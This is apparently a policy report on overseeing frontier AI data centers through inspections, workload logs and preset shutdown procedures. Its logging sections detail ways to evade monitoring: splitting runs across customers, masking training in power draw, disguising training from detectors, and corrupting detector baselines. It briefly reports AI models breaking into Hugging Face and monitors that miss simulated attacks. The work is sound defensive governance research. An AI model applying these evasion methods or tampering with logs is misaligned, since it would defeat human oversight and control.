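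Employees and contractors at a reactor may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The rule matters most for problems that people can fix quickly. For example, a colleague could have woken the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom by phoning the control room.

A data center license could copy the office requirement and the ban on warnings almost word for word, but the access term needs more work. Much of what matters in a cluster happens in software, so a resident inspector with a door badge but no account on the scheduling system would see mostly cabinets and pipes. "Equivalent to employees" is also vague at a company where technicians can enter the halls but only a few engineers can open the files that hold a model. A license should list the systems to which the inspector gets read-only access.

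The NRC is now cutting its inspections. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) puts the routine program at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, down from about 2,165 in 2000. The current figure is roughly one full-time employee's working year, although several people share the work. The cuts began in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to check the minimum number of items instead of the usual number, moved cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three, and reduced one engineering team from seven people to six.

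The commissioners approved much larger changes on March 25, 2026. Together with the 2025 changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, these would reduce routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC, 2026). *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the new total as 1,245 hours a year. Each operating plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from visiting teams. Inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency has not decided whether newer types of reactor will need resident inspectors.

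The staff justified the cut mainly by the industry's safety record. King reports that events that could have led toward a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and that emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half their early rate. Whether or not that record supports so deep a cut, an AI authority would start with no such record, so it would have good reason to inspect heavily at first and to write down minor faults that the NRC's inspectors will now often leave out of their reports.

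### Access to telecom sites and records

The FCC's inspection powers are older and narrower. Section 303(n) of the Communications Act lets the agency inspect the radio equipment of licensed stations, and FCC rules require broadcasters to admit its staff during business hours or whenever the station is operating. These inspections are among the simpler ones in government because an inspector can measure whether a transmitter is using the right frequency and power. Under section 220, the FCC may also examine the accounts and records of telephone carriers at any time.

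Some inspection rights address security concerns about foreign ownership. When a foreign company wants to buy an American carrier, a group of security agencies known as Team Telecom can ask the buyer to sign a security agreement, and the FCC can make compliance a condition of its approval. In 2003, a company owned by Singapore's government was buying control of Global Crossing, which ran a worldwide fiber-optic network. The published security agreement required Global Crossing to have a network operations center in the United States that government officials could visit on 30 minutes' notice.

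Half an hour is also reasonable for a data center, because it gives the operator time to find an escort but not to rebuild several months of logs. The agreement also named a particular kind of site, which leaves less to dispute when inspectors arrive than a general promise to cooperate would.

A right to visit does little good if the government rarely uses it, as with China Telecom Americas, which received only two site visits in more than a decade. An AI license could require a minimum number of inspections each year, and the statute could require the authority to report to the legislature when it misses that number. Otherwise, the inspection condition could fall out of use without anyone formally removing it.

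### American reviews of foreign data centers

An American export program, the Data Center Validated End User authorization, came closest to giving a government inspection rights over AI data centers. The Commerce Department created it in October 2024 to let data centers abroad that passed a security review receive advanced American chips without a separate export license for each shipment. Owners had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials and supply information about their customers, physical and digital security, and ties to countries of concern.

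This arrangement depends on consent. The owner gives access in return for chips, and the host government has to tolerate the visit. If the owner later refuses access, the United States can withdraw the authorization and stop further shipments, but it can't easily recover the chips that have already arrived.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the authorization with two others, one for companies operating in many countries and one for those operating in a single country. The government later rescinded the rule without ever enforcing it. The program therefore provides useful terms but little experience of how the reviews would work. Its terms cover where chips go and who uses them, so a reviewer could approve a site without asking whether anyone there could stop a training run.

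### Britain's investigation clause

Britain's government wants inspection powers that an AI incident would trigger. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on October 12, 2026, that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan also announced plans for a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

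A week later, the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper reports that the clause is meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that regulations and an industry consultation will follow. Many of the details would therefore come after the Bill had passed.

In a critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer anywhere in the world could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data center used its model.

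The clause could cover a developer in California that has no British data center, which an operating license could not. But a power to investigate incidents may not allow officials to make routine counts of chips at a site that has had no incident. British officials also could not enter a building in Virginia without permission, so in practice they would depend on documents, remote tests and the developer's wish to keep its British customers.

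Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it, and that regulation already slows British access to new models. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The complaint about timing is fair, but the figures are weaker evidence against inspections, because the delays predate the clause and an inspector can count chips without delaying a release.

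The clause was not yet law in late November. On November 24 the House of Commons rejected a change to Lords Amendment 33 by 278 votes to 93, with Conservatives casting 86 of the votes for the change, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). That record identifies the amendment only by number, so the vote may not have concerned the AI clause. Even if it did, MPs rejected only a change to the amendment, not the amendment itself.

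### Warrants and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, also limits inspections in the United States. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace-safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the nonpublic part of a business without the owner's consent. But the Court also made such warrants easy to get. An inspector needs no evidence of a violation if a neutral plan determined which businesses to visit, and can get the warrant without telling the business. Choosing licensed clusters at random should qualify as a neutral plan, and inspectors could still arrive unannounced.

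Closely regulated industries get less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to take the place of a warrant.

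In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly. A city ordinance let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck it down because hotelkeepers had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before complying. The Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they needed licenses, partly because running one posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare."

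After *Patel*, a license clause in which the holder agrees to warrantless inspections would probably not be enough by itself to make them lawful. If it were, a city could avoid the ruling by adding the same clause to every hotel license.

A detailed licensing statute limited to the largest clusters would have a better chance. Opponents would argue that an industry can't be closely regulated when its first serious regulation is the law under challenge. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court rejected the idea that only long-standing regulation counts, because new industries with enormous dangers, such as nuclear power, could then never qualify. The government would have to persuade judges that frontier-scale clusters are comparably dangerous, which it would also need to show to defend the license under *Horne*.

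The need for surprise inspections is easy to show for logs and running jobs, which an operator can change in seconds, but much harder to show for wiring. Careful drafting can meet the requirement to limit the inspectors. An AI statute should specify the rooms and types of record they may inspect, the hours of inspection, and how the authority chooses sites. 10 CFR 50.70 is a poor model for this because it allows whatever inspection "may be necessary to effectuate the purposes of the Act."

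Including a warrant procedure would still be prudent. If an operator refused entry, the authority could ask an on-call judge for a warrant within hours. The operator could raise objections with a judge before handing over records, and the fingerprint of those records taken on arrival would reveal any later editing. This is consistent with *Patel*, in which the Court accepted that police could guard a hotel register while the owner sought review.

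In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. Similarly, a data center operator's license might not waive tenants' rights in the files they keep on rented machines. Rental contracts would need to disclose the inspection terms and include the tenant's consent, and inspectors who wanted to read a tenant's files over its objection would probably need a warrant.

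### Trade secrets, customers and spies

Companies have good reasons to be nervous about inspectors. Competitors would value knowing the network layout of a large cluster or the number of chips used for an unreleased model. Companies also risk someone copying the model weights, which are the most expensive product in the building.

Arms-control inspectors deal with similar fears through managed access, which lets a site hide what an inspector doesn't need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country may cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to inspect. It must then make a reasonable effort to resolve their doubts in some other way. These rules have barely been tested in practice, because no country requested a challenge inspection in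 the treaty's first 25 years.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende uranium enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect their design. The two sides agreed that the machines would stay largely hidden and that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and valves. Inspectors don't need to know how a centrifuge works if they can account for the uranium going in and coming out.

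Inspectors can also use managed access, which limits what they see, in a cluster. Meters and network equipment outside a rack can show how heavily the rack is being used without revealing the model. Inspectors can compare fingerprints to confirm that a file of weights is unchanged, without opening or copying it. But managed access must have limits. An operator that could choose which racks were inspected would choose the empty ones, so the inspectors must choose the sample and be able to open any rack in it.

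Customer privacy is a smaller problem for ordinary inspections. An inspector needs to know which account used which chips and for how long, but not what a patient asked a medical chatbot. The Stored Communications Act already restricts what American providers may tell the government about their customers' messages. The inspection condition should exclude message contents, which criminal investigators can still seek through existing procedures.

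Espionage is the most serious of these objections. An inspector's laptop could carry malicious software into a cluster, and a foreign intelligence service would rather recruit one inspector who visits every major site than an employee at each. Security clearances reduce the risk of recruitment. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can also lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year.

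Clearances don't protect the authority from hacking. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for clearances. An authority with floor plans and security reports for every frontier-scale cluster would be an obvious target. It should keep as little of this information as possible, and detailed plans should stay at each site on computers with no outside connection. Inspectors could use equipment that never leaves the building.

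### Finding inspectors and keeping them independent

Staffing could limit inspections more than any of these legal or security problems. Placing two resident inspectors at each of 20 licensed clusters would take 40 people, not counting visiting specialists and replacements. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Narayan calls the world's leading body of its kind, has a little over 100 technical specialists for all its work. People who understand large clusters well enough to spot a disguised computing job could usually earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

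Even an established regulator can struggle with staffing and inspector training. Across the whole agency, the NRC hired 10 people and lost 173 in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year. Its inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found unclear guidance in those inspections and poorly defined expectations for keeping inspectors' training current. An AI authority would need cybersecurity skills for nearly every visit.

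The authority could use fewer experts by dividing the work. Electricians and technicians can count racks and trace cables after modest training, while a few software specialists cover several sites and do much of their checking remotely. Hiring private inspection firms would be faster, but a firm that wants repeat business from an operator has a reason to be lenient. The authority should therefore choose and pay the firm itself and recover the cost through license fees.

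Inspectors who spend years at one site may also grow too close to the people they inspect. They eat in the same cafeteria and rely on the site's engineers to explain unfamiliar equipment. The NRC has long limited a resident inspector's posting at one plant to seven years. That would be too long at a cluster, where hardware may be obsolete in half the time. Two or three years seems more reasonable, but each new resident may need months to learn the site.

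Rotating inspectors also doesn't help if they don't understand the evidence. Resident inspectors were working at Davis-Besse while acid corroded the reactor's lid, and GAO found that NRC staff had known of warning signs but hadn't recognized their importance. The assessors California proposes to place inside AI companies could have the same problem if they depend on company engineers to interpret what they find.

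The NRC's latest change to its security drills, in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, raises a different concern about independence. On April 3, 2026, the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, after which the plants will lead them and the agency will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The vote was part of a plan to run security inspections with about half the previous resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) attacked the decision as a loss of independent scrutiny. The group is a longtime critic of the agency, but its objection has merit because a company that designs its own test can avoid the weaknesses it knows about.

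An AI authority could let operators run most of their own tests but have a visiting inspector who has never worked at the site choose the racks, the hour and the row to shut down. The resident inspector would help the visitor find the equipment but would not know the selection in advance.

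## Workload logging

A workload log covers the time between inspectors' visits to a cluster, because the scheduling software can add an entry whenever a job starts or stops. No American or British law requires such a log for AI computing, but operators already collect much of the information to bill their customers.

### What an entry contains

An entry should let an authority work out who ran a job, how large it was and whether it matched what the customer declared. Here is an invented entry for one training job:

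| Field | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, owners, payment account | Operator |
| Chips | Serial numbers of 10,000 H100s | Operator |
| Time | Start and end, to the second | Operator |
| Power | 11 megawatts on average | Operator |
| Network traffic | Heavy between racks, little to the internet | Operator |
| Chip activity | 40% of top speed | Operator, if it collects chip readings |
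| Job type | Training a new model with 16-bit numbers | Tenant declares, operator checks |
| Code | Fingerprint of the program | Tenant |
| Saved weights | Fingerprints at the start, at each save and at the end | Tenant |

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with providers to examine what cloud companies already knew about their customers. The companies recorded who their customers were, which machines they rented and for how long. They also monitored power and network traffic to keep the service running, and some collected readings from individual chips. They generally could not inspect a customer's code, data or training settings, because they had designed their services to prevent it.

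The number of chip-hours is stronger evidence than the fields that need the tenant's cooperation, because the operator records it and the tenant can hardly alter it. A dishonest tenant could give a false name, or submit the fingerprint of the wrong program or the wrong file of weights. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can confirm which code is running inside it. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this technique promising but unproven in commercial use.

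At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI trains models on its own machines, so it could fill in every field of the log itself. This makes the log more complete but less trustworthy, because no other company keeps separate records that might contradict it.

### Calculating the size of a training run

Four numbers give the size of a run:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

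For 10,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their peak for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

If one job used all of Abilene's Blackwell chips for 30 days, in the same format and at the same share of peak, the total would be:

400,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP

The H100 cluster would take almost ten months to reach 10^26 operations, SB 1047's threshold for a covered model, while Abilene would take less than three days. An authority that received monthly logs could therefore learn of a run of that size at Abilene weeks after it ended.

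Billing records show how many chips were used and for how long, but not what share of their peak speed they reached. Without that, an authority knows only that the H100 run used at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Counters on the chips and measurements of the data moving through their memory can narrow the range. The log also needs to include the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it.

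An electricity meter provides an independent check on the total, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings only weakly limit the amount of hidden computing. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, and the chip's clock speed and voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator could run the declared job with as little energy as possible, turn down the fans and use the saved energy for a second job, and the meter reading would still be plausible for the declared job alone.

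Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work power readings could miss on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden job can use a faster format. One schedule that used the same energy as honest work hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, including repeating the declared work to see how much energy it needs, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. If the 5.9% figure held for Blackwell chips, Abilene could still hide about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a month, more than SB 1047's threshold.

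### Runs split among customers and sites

A developer can keep every log entry small by splitting a training run across data centers. Suppose extra duties begin at 10^26 operations, and ten customers at ten data centers each run the 10,000-chip job above. No operator sees more than 1.03 × 10^25 operations, but together the customers train one model with just over 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to structuring, in which a bank customer breaks up a large transaction to avoid a report to the government.

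A developer could split a training run among ten customers working in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous one saved. An authority with all ten logs could notice that the final fingerprint of one job matched the starting fingerprint of the next. The developer could prevent an exact match by changing one number in the file, so the authority should also look for common owners, payment accounts and programs. The log should record computing speed as well as total computation, so that the authority can question a customer that rents enough chips to train a frontier model and leaves after a week, even if its total is well below the threshold.

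If the customers work at the same time, they have to combine their results at intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that when developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the sites synchronized every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 30-day run would involve more than 1,100 exchanges. Two accounts whose traffic peaked at the same time that often would stand out, but only to someone who could see both. Cloud companies don't ordinarily see one another's traffic records, and a developer can lengthen the intervals to obscure the pattern.

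*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is, like Barnett, skeptical of monitoring internet traffic. It is more optimistic about tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, limiting unregistered hardware and using ordinary intelligence and police work. That is a reason to link records by chip and owner first and treat network traffic as supporting evidence. A licensing authority would already have the serial numbers of chips at licensed sites, but no logs from clusters too small to need a license.

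### Telling training from inference

A tenant could also declare a training run as inference, but the two use the chips differently. During training, the model processes some data, then the software works out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computing as processing the data. The chips in a large cluster calculate together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. They send a lot of data to one another and little to the internet. During inference, power use is less regular because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

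Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, the highest anyone has measured across a wide range of chips. They ran about 160 kinds of job on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including data center chips from the A100 to the B200. Once a second, they read nine built-in counters, which measure things like power, temperature and memory use but reveal nothing about the content of the job. A program trained on these readings caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work.

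Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises, 20 families in all, and improved the detector after each round. To simulate a disguise that a regulator had not foreseen, they tested the detector on each family after training it only on the others. Its accuracy in these tests averaged 92.2%. The most successful disguises relied on knowledge of an earlier detector's inner workings, and the final detector caught these 43% to 87% of the time. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. That result matters more for a frontier-scale cluster, although the largest test used only eight GPUs.

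These results assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. Software under the operator's control normally reads them, so a dishonest operator could send fake readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models.

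It also caught three of four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small add-on to the model, leaving the original weights unchanged. Detection of this disguise fell to between 48% and 88%, but rose to at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the short dip in power when the weights change. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer using one would need more chips or more time, and either would add to its log.

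A different approach is to train a detector on permitted work and have it flag anything else. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described this approach in a 2024 report on verifying international agreements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it on one H200 running a small model. The detector learned from recordings of the chip idling, reading prompts and generating text. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

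One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a building with 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. The authority would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms that many chips raise at the same time, which a large training run should cause.

The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector stopped catching one form of hidden training altogether. It showed no sign of a fault and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors should therefore choose and supervise the jobs they record.

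Putting a sensor on every GPU would be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one power meter for a whole facility could detect training instead. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise they tried varied the amount of work in each training step. It could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter detected 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small real training test, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

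Those figures come from simulated power data, and data from a real site would be messier. Other repetitive work can produce a similar rhythm in power use. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out that rhythm, and a data center might install them anyway to protect the grid. The authority would then need a meter on the chips' side of the batteries.

A facility meter would also be of little use during ordinary operation at a site like Abilene, where OpenAI is allowed to train models, because its readings could not distinguish an approved training run from an unapproved one. A meter would be more useful in a hall licensed only for inference, or after an order to halt all training.

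### The difficulty with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building frontier models, mixes training with inference. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers often generate the attempts, which is inference, on one group of chips and update the weights on another, then send the new weights back to the first group. A sensor on the first group would record activity very much like that of a public chatbot.

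Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example produce attempts, and all the chips run at the same fraction of their peak speed. If the log counted only the other 2,000 chips as training, it would record a run of 10^25 operations as 2 × 10^24.

Timing is also a problem. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete weight update, but if updates come several minutes apart, most five-second recordings will contain none.

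A log can partly address this by treating all the chips that serve one job as a single entry and counting all their work toward the job's size. Undeclared reinforcement learning should also leave evidence in the weights. A public chatbot may keep the same weights for weeks, but in reinforcement learning they change repeatedly, and each new version has to reach the chips producing the attempts. For a model the size of the largest open ones, each update could require sending about a terabyte. Regular transfers of that size would justify asking the tenant for fingerprints of the weights. Barnett cautions that the sharp line between training and inference is a feature of current methods and may blur further.

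### Making records hard to alter

Chained fingerprints make it difficult to change a log later. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody edits Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the editor has to rewrite everything that follows. An operator who controls the whole log could do this. But if the operator must send the newest fingerprint to the authority every hour, a rewritten chain will not match the authority's copies. Each fingerprint is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the jobs.

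Chaining protects an entry only after the operator has written it, so a false entry would stay in the log unchanged. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early way to catch false entries. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage. If the operator knew the schedule, it could load harmless weights just before each copy.
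2. The software computes a fingerprint of the copy and stores it on the chip, where the operator can't change it, or sends it to the authority's server.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them, including the data, the settings and earlier saved versions. The authority then tests whether training in that way would really have produced those weights.

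Inspectors may need to check only a few chips when a training run is large. Suppose the limit is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations and a company owns 100,000 H100s. By Shavit's calculation, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within a month of its end. Each chip would need to save a copy of the weights in its memory only once every ten days on average.

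Shavit acknowledged that the design had unsolved problems. The chip's built-in software would have to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modeling, and locate the weights in memory. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip might defeat even good protections, so inspectors would look for physical damage.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, considered chips that could report how much computing a job used without exposing the model or data. They listed protection against attackers with a government's capabilities as one of the unsolved problems. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, spread verification over six layers instead of relying on the chip alone. Some layers use equipment outside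 the chip, such as taps on network cables, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. An authority could copy this approach without waiting for new chips by requiring its own meters and network taps when an operator builds a cluster.

Another method Baker and colleagues analyze is to rerun part of the work. Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the original, but rerunning a random sample can take much less. A 30-day run contains 4,320 ten-minute segments. If the developer falsified 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false segment about 95% of the time. Rerunning those 60 would take 1.4% of the original computing. If the developer falsified only 1%, the authority would need to rerun about 290 segments for the same chance, which would take 6.7% of the original computing.

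If the authority reran a declared training job, it would have to allow for small differences, because the same job can give slightly different results each time. It would also need access to the developer's data and weights, perhaps on a locked computer at the site. A successful rerun confirms only that the declared job took place, so the authority would still need meters and chip counts to look for a second job running at the same time.

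Anyone falsifying a log would have to make it agree with the bills, the meters, the network records and the rerun samples, which is harder if different people control each source. An AI system could also tamper with records if it could reach the computers that store them. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, it would be unwise to assume that a capable model could not do so. The logging computers should accept new entries from the cluster but no edits or commands, and no AI system should hold their passwords.

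Most mismatches between sources will probably have an innocent cause, such as a faulty sensor or an inaccurate clock. A license could give the operator a day to explain a mismatch before inspectors arrive. Barnett describes two harsher options for an authority that has lost all confidence in the monitoring. It could demand to see everything the chips run, or it could switch them off.

### How long to keep the records

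The NRC's recordkeeping rule, 10 CFR 50.71, requires a reactor operator to keep the records that its license and the agency's regulations call for. Many of these requirements set a retention period. If one doesn't, the operator must keep the record until the NRC terminates the license, which may be decades later. The operator must also protect the records against tampering and loss.

An FCC rule, 47 CFR 42.6, has long required telephone companies to keep billing information on toll calls for a shorter period, 18 months. This information covers the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The rule does not require companies to keep any record of what people said.

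The telephone rule is the better guide to what a workload log should contain, but its 18-month retention period is too short for the main entries. A model can stay in use for years after training, and people may not discover a dangerous ability until long afterward. The operator should keep the main entries until its license ends, as a reactor operator would, but could delete the detailed readings after 18 months unless an investigation or halt order required it to keep them.

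Storage is not a serious obstacle for the slower readings. If each of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used takes four bytes a second, 50,000 chips produce about 156 gigabytes a day, or 57 terabytes a year. Readings of electrical current take far more space. Kimpson sampled one chip almost 200,000 times a second, and doing the same for 50,000 chips would produce about 1,700 terabytes a day. An operator could keep only the alarms and short samples of those recordings.

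### Privacy and trade secrets

Workload logs raise the same trade-secret concerns as inspections, and detailed physical readings add to them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used such readings to recover a model's structure and weights. A license that required power readings at very short intervals could therefore create a new way to steal the models it was meant to control.

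The simplest protection is to leave prompts, answers, training data and model weights out of the log. The license would also forbid the authority to use the log for other purposes, such as taxes or immigration. As with inspections, ordinary users would lose very little privacy. But the authority could not tell a model trained on medical images from one trained to write malicious software. To find out, it would have to ask the developer or test the model.

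Delaying the authority's access to the details of a job protects commercial plans, because after six months, for example, most of those details would be worth little to a competitor. But they would also arrive too late to help stop a run that takes only weeks. A workable compromise is to send the authority a few facts immediately, such as the total computation used and any alarms, and to delay the rest. The authority would then sometimes have to decide whether to order a halt without knowing much about the job.

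Sealed storage lets the operator record more while showing the authority less. The detailed log stays at the site in encrypted form, and opening it requires both the operator's key and the authority's. A judge could hold a spare copy of the operator's key in case the operator lost it or refused to cooperate. The operator could not secretly read a tenant's entries, and a thief who broke into the authority's computers would get only one of the two keys. However, officials can't search sealed logs for runs split among several companies. To allow such searches, the license would have to leave the customer's identity, the job's total computing and the fingerprints of its weights unsealed.

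## Preset shutdown procedures

An authority can learn from workload logs that it needs to stop a job, but how fast the job stops depends on what the operator's staff do in the next few minutes. They will do better if someone has already decided who gives the command, what to turn off first and how long each step may take. A license could require the operator to write these decisions down in advance. American reactor operators already work to such time limits, and American phone companies have a protocol for checking that an order to cut service is genuine.

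### Time limits in reactor licenses

Every American power reactor license includes technical specifications, a set of operating limits that the company proposes and the NRC approves. The governing regulation, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*, as of July 2026), requires limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure, and automatic devices that act before the plant reaches those limits. If the plant exceeds a limit anyway, the company must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission. The specifications also list equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. If any of it fails, the company must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.

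The regulation leaves the deadlines to the specifications. In one example from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a template for reactors designed by Westinghouse, a plant has seven days to repair a failed subsystem. If it misses that deadline, it must stop the chain reaction within six hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36 hours.

A general rule called LCO 3.0.3 (for "limiting condition for operation") covers cases in which the specifications offer no remedy or the company has not carried it out in time. Staff must start acting within one hour and then meet three deadlines, all counted from the same moment:

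- **7 hours:** hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the cooling water still very hot.
- **13 hours:** hot shutdown, with the water below 350°F.
- **37 hours:** cold shutdown, with the water no hotter than 200°F.

Staff at a nuclear plant can stop a shutdown partway if they fix the fault that required it. A plant that exceeds a safety limit on the reactor core must reach hot standby within one hour. Even when the specifications require action "immediately," the NRC defines this as "without delay and in a controlled manner."

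LCO 3.0.3 is a useful model for data centers because it requires the company to stop without waiting for an order. Its deadlines start as soon as the condition applies, whereas the NRC spent months arguing with FirstEnergy over Davis-Besse. The 37 hours reflect how slowly a reactor cools and are irrelevant to a data center. A cluster's license could list the workload log, the shutdown switches and the emergency phone line as equipment that must be working. If the log failed, for example, the operator might have 24 hours to repair it before having to pause training.

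OpenAI adopted a similar default for its own staff after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

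A preset shutdown rule works only if the monitoring system detects the danger. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected every time and that the monitoring reliably caught only eight. An automatic alarm is a useful trigger for a pause, but a license should not make it the only one.

### Checking that an order is genuine

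After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut cellular service in four New York tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. The result was disorder at a time when people most needed their phones, according to NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended a single process for such decisions. On March 9, 2006, the federal agency then responsible for emergency communications approved one, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). It had four steps:

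1. A state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that service should stop, either in one place, such as a tunnel, or across a whole metropolitan area.
2. The National Coordinating Center, a federal contact point for phone companies, asked the requester a set series of questions to test whether the shutdown was necessary.
3. The center confirmed that the request was authentic and notified the companies in the area.
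4. When the danger had passed, the center used a similar process to restore service.

Under SOP 303, the companies had to recognize only one caller and did not have to judge whether an unknown caller really worked for a state government. An AI authority could use the same arrangement, with a duty officer who questions the official requesting the halt and then contacts the operator. But SOP 303 was voluntary, according to a case summary by midpage, a legal research service, so a license would have to make compliance mandatory.

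DHS kept the procedure secret. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, requested a copy in 2012, DHS first said it couldn't find one. It later argued in court that publication would help criminals impersonate officials and get past the checks, which could lead to a bombing. A federal appeals court ruled in February 2015 that DHS could withhold much of the document, and DHS released a partly redacted version that July.

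An AI authority could avoid most of this dispute by publishing the shutdown procedure and keeping the telephone numbers, code words and cryptographic keys secret. It can safely disclose who may order a halt, what questions the duty officer asks and what the operator does next.

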